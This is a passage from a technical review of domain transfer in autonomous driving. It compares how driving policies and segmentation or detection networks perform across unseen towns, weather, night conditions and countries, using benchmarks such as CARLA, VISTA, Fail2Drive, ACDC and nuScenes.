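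CILRS transferred worse when it was trained on more data from the same town. With 100 hours of driving instead of 10, its success rate in the empty new town with new weather fell from 91% to 55%, and the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. Codevilla and colleagues traced many such failures to what they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car that is standing still almost always stays still at the next moment, so the policy learns not to accelerate at low speed and may never start again after stopping. With the extra data, the policy ran fewer red lights in training conditions (27%, down from 47%) but more in the new town and weather (78%, up from 64%).

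Two copies of CILRS trained with only the random seed changed could also drive quite differently. One tended to run into other cars, while the other stopped too much and ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues estimated how much success varied with the seed across 12 training runs. Starting from ImageNet weights cut the variation from 23% to 4% in empty streets but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. A difference of a few points between two conditions therefore means little if it comes from a single trained policy.

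In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained every policy five times to account for chance in training. They also kept the weather the same and removed all other traffic, so that only the town changed. Their best method, trained in two towns, completed 36.6% of runs in one unseen town (95% confidence interval 30.5 to 42.7%) and 85.6% in another (84.0 to 87.2%), so chance in training can't explain the gap. Each town had only six routes, and those in the first town may have been harder for any policy. Still, a single test town, as in the 2017 benchmark and NoCrash, gives a poor estimate of how much performance drops in a new town.

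### Five conditions in VISTA

The widest of these experiments is *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, by Mallak and Maalouf, who describe any drive by five factors:

- scene, either rural or urban;
- season;
- weather, which can be dry, rain or snow;
- time, either day or night;
- other road users, either cars or animals.

These factors give 96 combinations, and they tested those that their simulator could supply. They trained most of their policies on 14 recorded drives from a single combination, a rural road on a dry summer day with cars. The tests then changed one, two or three factors.

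*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that replays recordings of real drives instead of using 3D models of towns. At each step, the program moves the simulated car as the policy commands and finds the recorded frame taken nearest to its new position. It projects that frame into three dimensions and redraws the scene from where the car now is. If the car drifts left, the policy's next image shows the road from further left. The tests are therefore closed-loop and capture the errors that build up along a drive, and the images stay close to real ones.

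Each episode lasted 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or 6.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 90 m. It succeeded if no event, such as the car leaving the road, ended it early. The drops below are relative to success in each policy's training conditions, averaged over policies.

| What changed | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
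| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to moderate rain | 6.9% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.0% |

In the CARLA tests, a new town reduced performance far more than new weather did, but here the time of day mattered as much as the scene. Mild rain had little effect on performance in either simulator. The comparison is loose because the CARLA tests included no night conditions.

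The effects of the factors are not additive. Moving to a city at night reduced performance by 28.6%, which is less than either change alone and well below the roughly 62% expected from adding the two effects. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides. By contrast, a change of season combined with a change from day to night was among the worst shifts they found.

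The recordings may explain some of this. VISTA can't darken a recorded street, so each condition comes from separate drives, probably on different roads. One strong policy succeeded on 60.6% of city episodes on a dry summer day, 80.7% in summer rain and 84.8% at night. Rain should not make a city street easier to drive, so the rainy and dark recordings probably came from easier streets. A camera policy that Amini and colleagues trained on recordings from varied conditions also did better at night, straying more than 2 m from the human driver's path in 0.8% of tests, compared with 8% by day. If the night roads were easier in Mallak and Maalouf's tests too, the true drop caused by darkness is larger than 31%.

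The most extreme seasonal figure, 84.6%, has a similar weakness. The one autumn-trained policy they describe learned from a single recorded drive, so the figure may be due more to that drive than to autumn.

#### Frozen features from general images

The largest gains came from the representation. Mallak and Maalouf compared networks that learned visual features from the driving data alone with networks that started from the features of a foundation model, a large network that other researchers have already trained on general images, often from the internet. The foundation model's weights stayed frozen, and only a small driving network on top of it learned from the recordings.

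| Policy | Mean success outside training conditions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretrained features | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Small vision transformer, no pretrained features | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Same, on DINO features | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Same, on CLIP features | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Same, on BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

A vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are foundation models. The simulator runs at 30 steps a second, which leaves 33 ms for each decision, and none of the three was fast enough on the hardware used. A policy with BLIP-2 features takes so long to make one decision that a car at 50 km/h covers about 33 m in that time. Success is 4.5 points lower with DINO features than with BLIP-2 features, but DINO is nearly 60 times as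 fast.

Pretrained features still helped when more conditions changed at once. The small vision transformer without them succeeded on every episode in its training conditions, but on only 63% with one factor changed, 56% with two and 49% with three. With BLIP-2 features, the success rates for one, two and three changes were 89%, 88% and 90%.

Those averages include one weak result, for transfer from the country to the city. With BLIP-2 features, a policy trained on rural summer days still succeeded on 92.1% of episodes at night and 99.1% on snowy winter roads, but only 60.6% in a city by day. The features seem to carry over across light and season, as one would hope for changes in how things look. They help much less on city streets, where the driving network needs steering knowledge that it did not learn on country roads.

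Giving the network 16 consecutive frames, so that it could see motion, did not help. The vision transformer's mean success fell from 57.2% to 49.2%, and its success was only 61% even in its training conditions. Mallak and Maalouf describe these policies as more resilient to the first change, but a policy that starts at 61% can drop by fewer percentage points than one that starts higher.

#### Which training data helped

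Mallak and Maalouf also varied the training recordings. They report that going from 5 recorded drives to 14 raised mean success outside the training conditions by 11.8 points, but the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. A fairer comparison from their own results, between 5 summer drives and 14, shows a gain of 4.8 points. A policy trained on a single autumn drive succeeded more often than the one trained on five spring drives (51.5% against 45.4%), so the choice of drives mattered about as much as their number.

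They also conclude that training in winter snow protects best against a single change, with 98% success, compared with 65% for summer training. However, in the fullest list of test conditions they give, only one differs from the winter training set by a single factor. It replaces cars with animals, which is one of the mildest changes. The summer policy's single-factor tests included the city and night. With two factors changed, the winter and summer policies performed about the same, at 49% and 50%.

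The evidence for varied training data is better. Adding rural summer nights to the BLIP-2 policy's training data of rural summer days raised success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, although neither training set included a city. Adding city days as well raised success in a rainy city from about 80% to 93.1%, but lowered it on snowy country roads from 99.1% to 94.1%. Success in the original training condition fell by between one and two points. A developer who expects to drive in many conditions would probably accept these losses for the gains elsewhere.

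### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

The tests so far change the setting of a drive, but moving to another place also brings unfamiliar objects and situations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates these with 100 pairs of CARLA routes, averaging 219 m, in one large town. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something that CARLA's standard scenarios lack. In one pair, a pedestrian crosses the road on the first route and an animal crosses on the second. The comparison doesn't test light or weather.

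Fail2Drive tested seven published models, most of which use cameras and one of which adds lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Success rates fell by 22.8% on average. All drops in Fail2Drive are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data, extended to handle the new scenarios, still solved 95% of the changed routes, so the routes were possible to drive.

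The size of the drop depended mainly on what had changed. For the four models that drove well on the ordinary routes, these are the changes in a score that combines driving score and success rate:

| Model | Must slow or stop for an unfamiliar object | Must steer round an unfamiliar obstacle | Needs unfamiliar behaviour | Should ignore a distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD (cameras) | −5.6% | −27.1% | −46.6% | +4.1% |
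| SimLingo (one camera, with a language model) | −9.0% | −32.2% | −64.2% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | −7.8% | −30.6% | −43.9% | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 (given the true object positions) | −6.2% | −44.4% | −59.7% | −13.7% |

The models' performance dropped least, by about 4% on average, on routes where they only had to ignore a distraction. On routes where they had to react, braking transferred best. Models that had learned to stop for people mostly stopped for animals too, especially upright ones such as deer and zebras, though they often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles.

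Steering around obstacles transferred poorly. The models had learned to go around a construction site, but they were often responding to a particular object rather than the blocked lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0. When they removed the cones but left the sign, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0.

PlanT is the most informative case for deciding what to transfer. It receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so darkness, fog or an odd-looking obstacle cannot hide anything from it, yet it still lost a quarter of its combined score. Its failures come from the planner, so repairing perception in a new domain would not fix them.

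The behaviour column is harder to interpret, because one route in a pair might be completely blocked, so that the car has to wait a minute, while the other is an ordinary empty road. The drop therefore reflects both the unfamiliarity of the situation and its greater difficulty. In the most striking failure, all four models fell from about 100 to 0 when there was a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a street on it. The pairs that swap one obstacle for another are better evidence, because both routes require the same manoeuvre.

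### Perception layers that had already seen the test towns

A zero-shot test is clean only if no part of the network, including any pretrained part, was trained on the test conditions. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) started with LMDrive, an existing driving model that reads camera images, lidar and written instructions through a language model with 7 billion parameters. LMDrive was too slow to act on every new frame, so they froze it and added a small network that uses its internal state and the latest frame to plan the path 20 times a second. They trained the small network only on Town 5.

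The new system covered 94.0% of its routes in Town 5, 84.3% in Town 1 and 94.4% in Town 2, but its frozen perception layers and language model came from LMDrive, whose makers had trained them on every town. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call only the small network zero-shot. The experiment shows that a new planner needs data from only one town if the layers beneath it have already been trained on the others. It doesn't show how the whole system would do in a town from which nobody had data, which is the situation a company faces when it enters a new city.

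Even with this advantage, safe driving transferred less well than route completion. On routes several kilometres long in Town 3, the system covered 85.4% of the distance but hit so many cars and ran so many red lights that its driving score was 2.96 out of 100. The original LMDrive covered only 12.7% but scored higher, at 5.98, mostly because it stood still. Each of these transfer results comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues saw scores vary by up to 1.6 points between runs.

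The foundation-model features in VISTA have a milder form of the same problem. DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 learned from huge image collections that very likely include city streets, night scenes and snow, so the test conditions were new to the driving network but probably not to the features. This matters less to a developer, who can download those models before entering a new city but would not yet have driving data from it. But the 84.0% to 88.5% results measure how well general visual knowledge carries over to driving, and are only weak evidence that networks can handle conditions absent from all their training data.

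General pretraining does not guarantee robustness either. Gerstenecker and colleagues allow it in Fail2Drive because tracing every image a large model has seen is impractical. They bar only training on the benchmark's own scenarios. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, still had one of the largest falls in success rate, from 79.3% to 55.0%.

For a fair test, researchers have to leave the target out of every earlier stage, including the choice of which saved version of the network to test. Khanzada and Kwon did this for their two test towns. Researchers can also train the perception layers twice, with and without the target towns, and report the difference, which would measure the advantage Li and colleagues' planner had.

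### What a simulated night or snowfall leaves out

CARLA's early versions offered midday and sunset but no night, so the 2017 and NoCrash findings on weather and light don't cover darkness. Their finding that new weather reduces performance only a little also depends on how severe the weather was. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a CILRS policy in heavy fog in the CARLA town where it had trained. With the camera alone, the policy succeeded on 52.4% of runs. When a second network blended simulated thermal images into the camera picture, the same policy succeeded on 96.5% without further training, so most of its failures came from the fog hiding things from the camera. The simulated thermal sensor may overstate the benefit, and nobody has repeated the driving test with a calibrated sensor on a real road.

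VISTA builds its night scenes from real recordings, so the images already contain the headlight beams of the car that recorded them. If the simulated car turns away from the original path, the light stays where the real car pointed it, and the policy never has to steer towards a part of the road that its own headlights have left dark. 3D simulators avoid this problem.

Snow in VISTA changes only the image. The simulator calculates the car's path from its speed and steering using a kinematic model, which leaves out the forces between tyre and road, so the car grips as well on snow as on dry tarmac. The 99.1% success on snowy roads is evidence that a policy can find its lane in a white landscape, but not that it would slow down enough to allow for the longer stopping distance on real snow.

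The choice of score can also reverse a comparison between policies. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three methods, all trained in one CARLA town, in four unseen towns. ChatScene-PPO had the highest success rate at 14.3%, followed by VLM-RL at 6.8% and DriveVLM-RL at 5.8%. But DriveVLM-RL had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for each of the others. With success rates this low, none of the three could be said to transfer.

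Some evidence suggests that simulator rankings hold on real roads. Amini and colleagues trained some policies to copy recorded human driving and others to drive in VISTA from awkward starting positions, with a controller supplying the correct steering. The copying policies had smaller steering errors on recordings, but the VISTA-trained policies strayed off the road far less often in closed-loop VISTA tests. The VISTA-trained policies also kept to their lane much better in a real car on a test track, with either a camera or lidar. Starting up to 2 m off centre and turned by 30 degrees, the VISTA-trained camera policy recovered 90% of the time, compared with 27% for the copying one. The track test did not measure how much performance either kind lost between day and night, so it supports VISTA's ranking of policies more than it supports the 31% figure for darkness.

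## Recorded drives in the dark and in bad weather

Recorded drives show how models perform in real darkness, fog, rain and snow, which simulators only approximate. These conditions affect readings from cameras, lidar and radar differently, because each sensor relies on a different kind of radiation.

### How darkness and weather affect each sensor

A camera collects less light in the dark, which makes its images noisier. The number of photons reaching a pixel fluctuates by about its square root, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons is uncertain by about 1%, and one that collects 100 by about 10%. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs the image, since a car at 50 km/h moves 46 cm in a thirtieth of a second. Headlights and street lamps also light the scene from unusual directions and leave parts of it black. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation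 for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) argues that night is harder than fog, partly because of these lighting patterns.

Fog scatters light from the object out of the camera's view and scatters other light into it. The usual model for the brightness of a pixel is

observed brightness = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)),

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. Foggy Cityscapes, a copy of Cityscapes with computed fog, uses densities of up to 0.02 per metre. In that fog, an object 50 m away keeps 37% of its contrast and one 100 m away keeps 14%, so distant pedestrians disappear long before nearby cars do. Rain puts streaks across the image and drops on the glass, and it makes the road reflect lamps like a mirror. Snow hides kerbs and lane lines.

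Lidar times the echoes of its own near-infrared laser pulses, so it works as well at night as by day. In fog, each pulse fades on the way out and again on the way back. If near-infrared light fades at the same rate as visible light, which is roughly true in fog, the echo from an object 50 m away has 14% of its clear-air strength, and the echo from 100 m has 2%. Weak echoes get lost in the sensor's noise. Droplets and snowflakes also send back echoes, which look like objects in mid-air, and a wet road can reflect the pulse away from the car and leave gaps in the measured ground.

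Car radar uses radio waves with a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller and barely disturb the waves. Raindrops are closer in size, so heavy rain weakens the signal by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre. At that rate, the signal loses a little over a third of its power on the way to a car 100 m ahead and back, which a radar can usually tolerate. Wet snow on the sensor's cover can do more harm.

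Radar's main weakness, in all weather, is its coarse angular resolution. An antenna 10 cm wide produces a beam about 2 degrees wide, which spreads to about 2 m at 50 m, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it into one echo. Radar also cannot read traffic lights or signs.

Darkness degrades only the camera, while fog degrades both the camera and the lidar. Training a network on camera, lidar and radar data from clear days alone does not teach it to rely more on radar in fog.

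### Matching and labelling the images

Dark Zurich and ACDC, two collections of camera images by Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, are standard tests of how well a network labels every pixel of a street scene in bad conditions. For Dark Zurich, they drove several laps of Zurich repeatedly on the same day, from daylight through twilight into night, and used GPS to pair each dark image with the nearest daytime one. For *ACDC* (2021), they recorded drives in fog, night, rain and snow on Swiss roads, each with a clear daytime drive along exactly the same route. They again used GPS to pair the images, but matched the two drives as whole sequences, which works better on routes that loop back on themselves.

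The daytime images help annotators label what they can't make out at night. For Dark Zurich, the annotator first marked the regions of a night image that she could identify with certainty, then used a daytime image from almost the same position to label as much of the rest as she could. Of the 367 million pixels labelled, 90 million, or about a quarter, were in regions that the annotators could not identify from the night image alone. Labels made without this help can be badly wrong. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 labelled night images in BDD100K, a large American driving collection, and found severe errors in about 70% of them, such as sky labelled as building.

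However, a daytime image can't show a pedestrian who was there only at night. Someone hidden in the dark may therefore have no label, and then a model isn't penalized for missing them. ACDC's annotators could also consult the surrounding video, which helps if the person was visible a moment earlier.

Dark Zurich has 201 labelled night images. ACDC has 4,006 labelled images, split almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow, and each took 3.3 hours to label on average. Its test images come from places that do not appear in its training images. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of each drive where the condition was intense, so ACDC scores are a better guide to performance in heavy fog and snow than on a drizzly day.

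### Scores of models trained on clear days

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested networks on ACDC that had trained only on Cityscapes, with no adaptation. These are the mIoU scores of three of them on the test images:

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |

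Trained on Cityscapes, HRNet scores 80.4 there but only 35.3 on all of ACDC. It was the best of the networks trained on ACDC's own labels, reaching 75.0, so most of the information it needed was still in the images. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that a network as powerful as HRNet can overfit to Cityscapes, which would explain why the older RefineNet, which scores lower on Cityscapes, beat it in bad conditions.

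Weather and darkness don't account for all of HRNet's 45-point drop, because ACDC also changes the streets and the camera, which sat in front of the windscreen at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The paired daytime images have no labels, so nobody could measure how much of the drop occurs in clear weather. Foggy Cityscapes isolates the effect of fog by adding computed fog to otherwise unchanged images. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, report that two small, fast networks fell from 69.1 to 54.2 and from 77.8 to 56.1 in its densest fog. These drops of 15 and 22 points are smaller than HRNet's 42-point drop in real fog, though the networks differ and computed fog leaves out wet glass and glare.

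Newer networks do far better. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) introduces SIFR, which trains a labelling network on top of two frozen foundation models, CLIP and DINOv2. The comparison below covers models trained on Cityscapes alone and tested on ACDC:

| Model | Fog | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021), convolutional | 64.3 | 24.3 | 49.8 |
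| HGFormer (2023), transformer | 69.9 | 52.7 | 68.6 |
| CMFormer (2024), transformer | 77.8 | 33.7 | 64.3 |
| SIFR (2026), frozen foundation models | 83.7 | 57.9 | 75.3 |

The two tables may use different ACDC images, so comparisons within a table are safer than comparisons between them. In the second table, the night score more than doubled from RobustNet to SIFR. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also credits foundation models with much of the recent progress. These models help networks that later adapt, too. *ICM* (2026) got a much stronger starting point for adaptation by putting the newer DINOv3 into an existing method.

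Night is still by far the hardest condition. SIFR scores 26 points lower at night than in fog and 17 points lower than in snow. As in the VISTA tests, the foundation models had very likely seen night streets in their own training.

Networks trained at night also transfer to bad weather better than networks trained in bad weather transfer to night. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of DeepLabv3+ on each ACDC condition. The night-trained copy scored 58.5 in fog, 55.6 in rain and 49.6 in snow, while the copies trained in those conditions scored 40.7, 46.0 and 38.0 at night. Leta and colleagues suggest this may be because fog, rain and snow change the channels of an image almost in step, with a correlation above 0.8, while at night the correlation is only about 0.5. A correction that suits a whole channel in fog may therefore work poorly in the dark.

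#### Brightening and confidence

Every method Sakaridis and colleagues tried for brightening night images lowered the score of a RefineNet trained by day. On Dark Zurich, RefineNet scored 28.5 on the untouched images, 23.0 after standard contrast adjustment, 22.4 and 17.9 after two learned brightening networks, and 7.2 after a network translated night into day. The processed images looked clearer but still did not look like the daytime images RefineNet had learned from.

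If a network can't identify part of an image, it could flag that part as uncertain so that the planner can slow down. To reward this, Sakaridis and colleagues let a network leave pixels unlabelled. An unlabelled pixel counts as correct if the annotator could not identify it from the night image, and as an error if she could. On ACDC, a DeepLabv3+ trained on the dataset's own labels scored 70.0 when it had to label every pixel. Using the network's confidence to decide which pixels to leave unlabelled lowered the average score to 67.8, whereas using the pixels the annotators had marked as unidentifiable raised it to 73.3. The network's confidence was therefore a poor guide to which pixels the annotators could not identify.

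### Editing a frame to see whether the plan changes

Pixel scores measure how accurately a network labels an image, but a mislabelled building may not affect the car's path. A more direct test of a driving model is to alter a recorded frame in a way that should not affect the driving and check whether the plan changes.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three models from a public steering contest on edited camera frames. The team added fog and rain with photo-editing filters, and changed brightness, contrast and camera angle. They counted a model's steering on an edited frame as an error if its squared difference from the human's exceeded λ times the model's average squared error on the original frames. At λ = 5, they found 4,448 errors in fog and 741 in rain. With this threshold, a model of typical accuracy could differ from the human by about 14 degrees before an error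 was counted, so each of these errors was large.

The totals are weak evidence about the conditions because they depend heavily on the model and on λ. The Rambo model made 4,112 of the 4,448 fog errors, and the Chauffeur model made 650 of the 741 rain errors. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the rain errors from 6,133 to 63.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's images looked false because the fog resembled smoke over a dimmed photograph and the rain was a set of lines without the blur that a wet lens causes. They trained a generative network on frames from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to redraw clear frames in those conditions. On the snow images, the steering of a model called Autumn changed by more than 10 degrees on 11,635 frames, compared with 334 frames for the steadiest model.

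Autumn also made 5,279 errors in rain, whether the tolerance was 10 degrees or 40. A model that struggled with rain would probably make some small errors as well as large ones, so something else may have gone wrong. Autumn steers by the motion between successive frames, and the generative network redraws each frame separately, so flicker between redrawn frames could look like motion. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the errors occur because Autumn has no memory of earlier frames.

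Both studies tested only steering. Neither measured how far a plan moves when something important changes, so they could not show whether a model was reacting too much to the weather or reacting strongly to everything.

### The Check-Up

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues made that comparison with the Check-Up, the test described earlier, which either erases a pedestrian from a frame or darkens the frame to look like night. To erase the pedestrian, they used the recorded position to find and cut out the figure, then filled in the background with an image-filling network. For the one policy that uses lidar, they also deleted the laser points at that position. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original frame but in only 8.5% of the edited ones.

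The night-style edit darkens the image, reduces its colour, tints it blue and adds noise. Before the tint and noise, a grey pixel at 50% brightness falls to about 10%, and a white pixel to 45%.

The Check-Up then measures two displacements over the next 2.5 seconds:

- F is the average distance between the plan with the pedestrian and the plan without.
- I is the average distance between the plan on the original frame and the plan on the darkened one.

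If removing the pedestrian moves a plan by 1 m on average and darkening moves it by 4 m, F/I is 0.25. A policy that responds to people and ignores harmless changes in lighting should have a ratio well above 1. All six policies were below 1 on the nuScenes frames:

| Policy | Sensors | Trained on | F/I | Planned speed after darkening | Clearance from pedestrian after darkening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
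| DiffusionDrive | front camera | nuPlan recordings | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m |
| LTF | front camera | nuPlan recordings | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | camera and lidar | nuPlan recordings | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m |
| SimLingo | one camera | CARLA simulator | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m |
| AutoVLA | three cameras | nuPlan and nuScenes | 0.44 | −0.3% | about 0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | four cameras | NVIDIA's fleet and public data | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m |

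NAVSIM takes its scenes from nuPlan. Three policies planned to drive faster in the dark and pass closer to the pedestrian. A car travelling at 8 m/s that sped up by 37% would be 7.4 m further along after 2.5 seconds than if it had kept its speed. The only policy that clearly slowed down also uses lidar, which the darkening did not change. This is consistent with lidar not needing outside light, but one policy is too few to show that lidar was the reason.

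Some policies had few collisions because they planned short distances rather than because they saw the pedestrians, which makes the extra speed more worrying. DiffusionDrive typically plans only half the distance the human driver covered, so it rarely reaches the pedestrian, but it loses some of that margin if darkness lengthens its plans. SimLingo plans more than twice the human's distance. With its input speed set to 8 m/s, its plans hit the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases. When the pedestrian was erased from the image, its plans would still have hit the person's recorded position in 36.6% of cases, so seeing the pedestrian did not reduce collisions.

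#### How rarely the plans avoided a pedestrian

Yang and colleagues used 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore to test whether the policies avoided pedestrians at all. They counted a response as avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre on average and added at least half a metre of clearance. The recorded car was standing still in most scenes, where not moving is usually correct, so they also ran tests with the speed given to the policies set to 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's future position. Only 15 of these (1.9%) counted as avoidance when the pedestrian was visible, and the typical plan neither slowed nor swerved.

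The 1.9% figure probably understates what the policies can do. The threshold rules out small corrections, so a plan that begins to brake gently within 2.5 seconds might not pass it. Changing only the stated speed also produces odd inputs. AutoVLA reads four successive frames, so it could receive images from a parked car with a stated speed of 8 m/s. But the policies also responded weakly by a more lenient measure. Yang and colleagues scored how much safer a plan became when the pedestrian was visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. The policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10, and the human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57.

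#### From Boston to Singapore

Yang and colleagues also tested whether their verdicts would hold where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. From 88 Boston frames, they wrote down seven predictions and then checked them on 148 frames from Singapore. Alpamayo 1.5 came out too late to take part, which left five policies. Four predictions held:

- Darkening moved every policy's plan further than removing the pedestrian did.
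- The policies kept nearly the same order by how far they planned to drive.
- They kept roughly the same order by how steady their plans were when an irrelevant pedestrian disappeared.
- SimLingo had the most collisions, and about as many with the pedestrian visible as without.

The result for steadiness is weak. The rank correlation was 0.60, exactly the threshold Yang and colleagues had set, and two random orderings of five policies agree at least that well about one time in six. Two of the three failed predictions were that the exact scores would stay close to their Boston values and that no policy would respond clearly to pedestrians. The third was a technical one about the direction of the plan changes. The pedestrian prediction failed because 148 frames were too few to rule out a modest response in two policies. Yang and colleagues conclude that a small test can indicate which policies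 will do better in a new domain but can't give their exact scores there.

The conclusion about lighting also needed the fewest frames, at most 14 for any policy. Showing that a policy responds to danger would take hundreds of frames in which it needs to react.

#### Limits of the Check-Up

F/I depends on how strongly the filter darkens the image. A milder filter would change the plans less and raise the ratio, so DiffusionDrive's 0.23 is specific to the filter used. Traces left by the image-filling network account for 5 to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. Darkness can also be a good reason to change a plan, since a careful driver often slows down at night. That could justify DiffusionDriveV2's slower plans, but not those of the three policies that sped up.

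The test is easier than a real night in that the filter leaves most pedestrians visible to a detector, whereas annotators could not identify a quarter of the labelled pixels in Dark Zurich from the night image alone. It is harder in that the filter adds no headlights, so it produces images that no driver would see. The test is also open-loop, so it can't show whether a policy that plans too fast in one frame would correct itself in the next.

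Yang and colleagues intend to replace the filter with recorded or physically simulated lighting. Matched drives like those in ACDC would provide real darkness, but traffic differs between the drives in each pair, so a change in the model's plan could be due to another car rather than the light.

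## Recorded drives in new places

Matched drives such as those in ACDC keep the streets the same and change only the conditions, but a drive in a new place changes the roads, the traffic and often the car's sensors at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a drop in performance. Several popular benchmarks are also unreliable tests of how a model handles new places, because the same streets appear in their training and test data and a model can score well by memorizing them.

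### From Germany to the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who defined the negative transfer gap, ran one of the first broad tests across countries in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*. They trained a lidar car detector on each of five public datasets and tested it on all five. One of these, KITTI, was recorded on clear days in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, while another, Waymo, was recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco in varied weather and light.

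A detector's 3D box around a car counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is above 70%. Average precision, a score from 0 to 100, is higher when the detector finds more of the real cars and raises fewer false alarms. On nearby, unobstructed cars in the Waymo data, a detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 and one trained on KITTI scored 11.9.

Most of that loss came from boxes of the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues accepted overlaps below 40% on the KITTI data, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as one trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars. Cars in Germany, where KITTI was recorded, tend to be smaller than American ones. The best-selling car in Germany was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 m long, while the American best-seller was a Ford pickup of about 5 m. Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector estimates where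 the far side is based on the cars it trained on.

A modest error in size is enough to fail the test. A box that is 20% too short and 10% too narrow and too low, but otherwise perfectly placed, covers 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65% of the true box and counts as a miss. Seen from above, where height doesn't matter, the overlap is 72% and the same box passes. Wang and colleagues reported both scores, and tried three ways to correct the KITTI detector for Waymo:

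| Version of the detector | Score from above | Score in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI, unchanged | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Average size difference added to each predicted box | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Trained further on KITTI scenes with resized cars | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Trained further on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |
| Trained on Waymo | 90.1 | 85.3 |

To resize the cars, they calculated how much longer, wider and taller the average Waymo car is than the average KITTI car. They enlarged every labelled car in the KITTI scenes by that amount, stretched the laser points inside it to match, and continued training the detector. A developer could do this without labelled American scenes by getting the average car sizes from vehicle registrations or sales figures, though Wang and colleagues took them from the Waymo labels in their main experiment. Adding the size difference directly to the predicted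 boxes worked less well in 3D, partly because the detector already draws somewhat larger boxes for larger cars, so adding the full difference makes them too big.

Giving each detected car its true size, while leaving its position and angle alone, raised the 3D score to 77.1. Size errors therefore accounted for about 65 of the 73 points lost. This is mostly label shift, because a five-metre pickup looks the same in both countries but is far more common in one of them.

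A change of country doesn't fully explain these results. A detector trained on Argoverse, which comes from Miami and Pittsburgh, also scored only 40.2 in 3D on Waymo, although both datasets are American. The sensors differ too, and Waymo has about ten times as many laser points on each car as nuScenes. *GBlobs* (2025) attributes part of the poor transfer between lidar datasets to such differences, because each lidar leaves its own pattern of points, which the detector learns to expect. A detector trained on nuScenes even scored higher from above on Waymo cars (78.8) than on nuScenes itself (73.4), where the sparser laser points make cars harder to find.

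### From Singapore to Boston with the same sensors

nuScenes used the same kind of car and the same sensors in Boston and Singapore, so comparing the two cities avoids the problem with lidar. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models for three tasks on the Singapore drives and tested them on the Boston ones. For comparison, they trained the same models on both cities, and they also tried adding artificial images to the Singapore data.

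| Test in Boston | Trained on Singapore | Singapore plus artificial images | Trained on both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects (mAP) | 10.2 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Labelling the surroundings as seen from above (mIoU) | 43.5 | 50.8 | 76.0 |
| Distance of the planned path from the human's | 1.05 m | 0.98 m | 0.87 m |
| Planned collisions | 0.44% | 0.35% | 0.37% |

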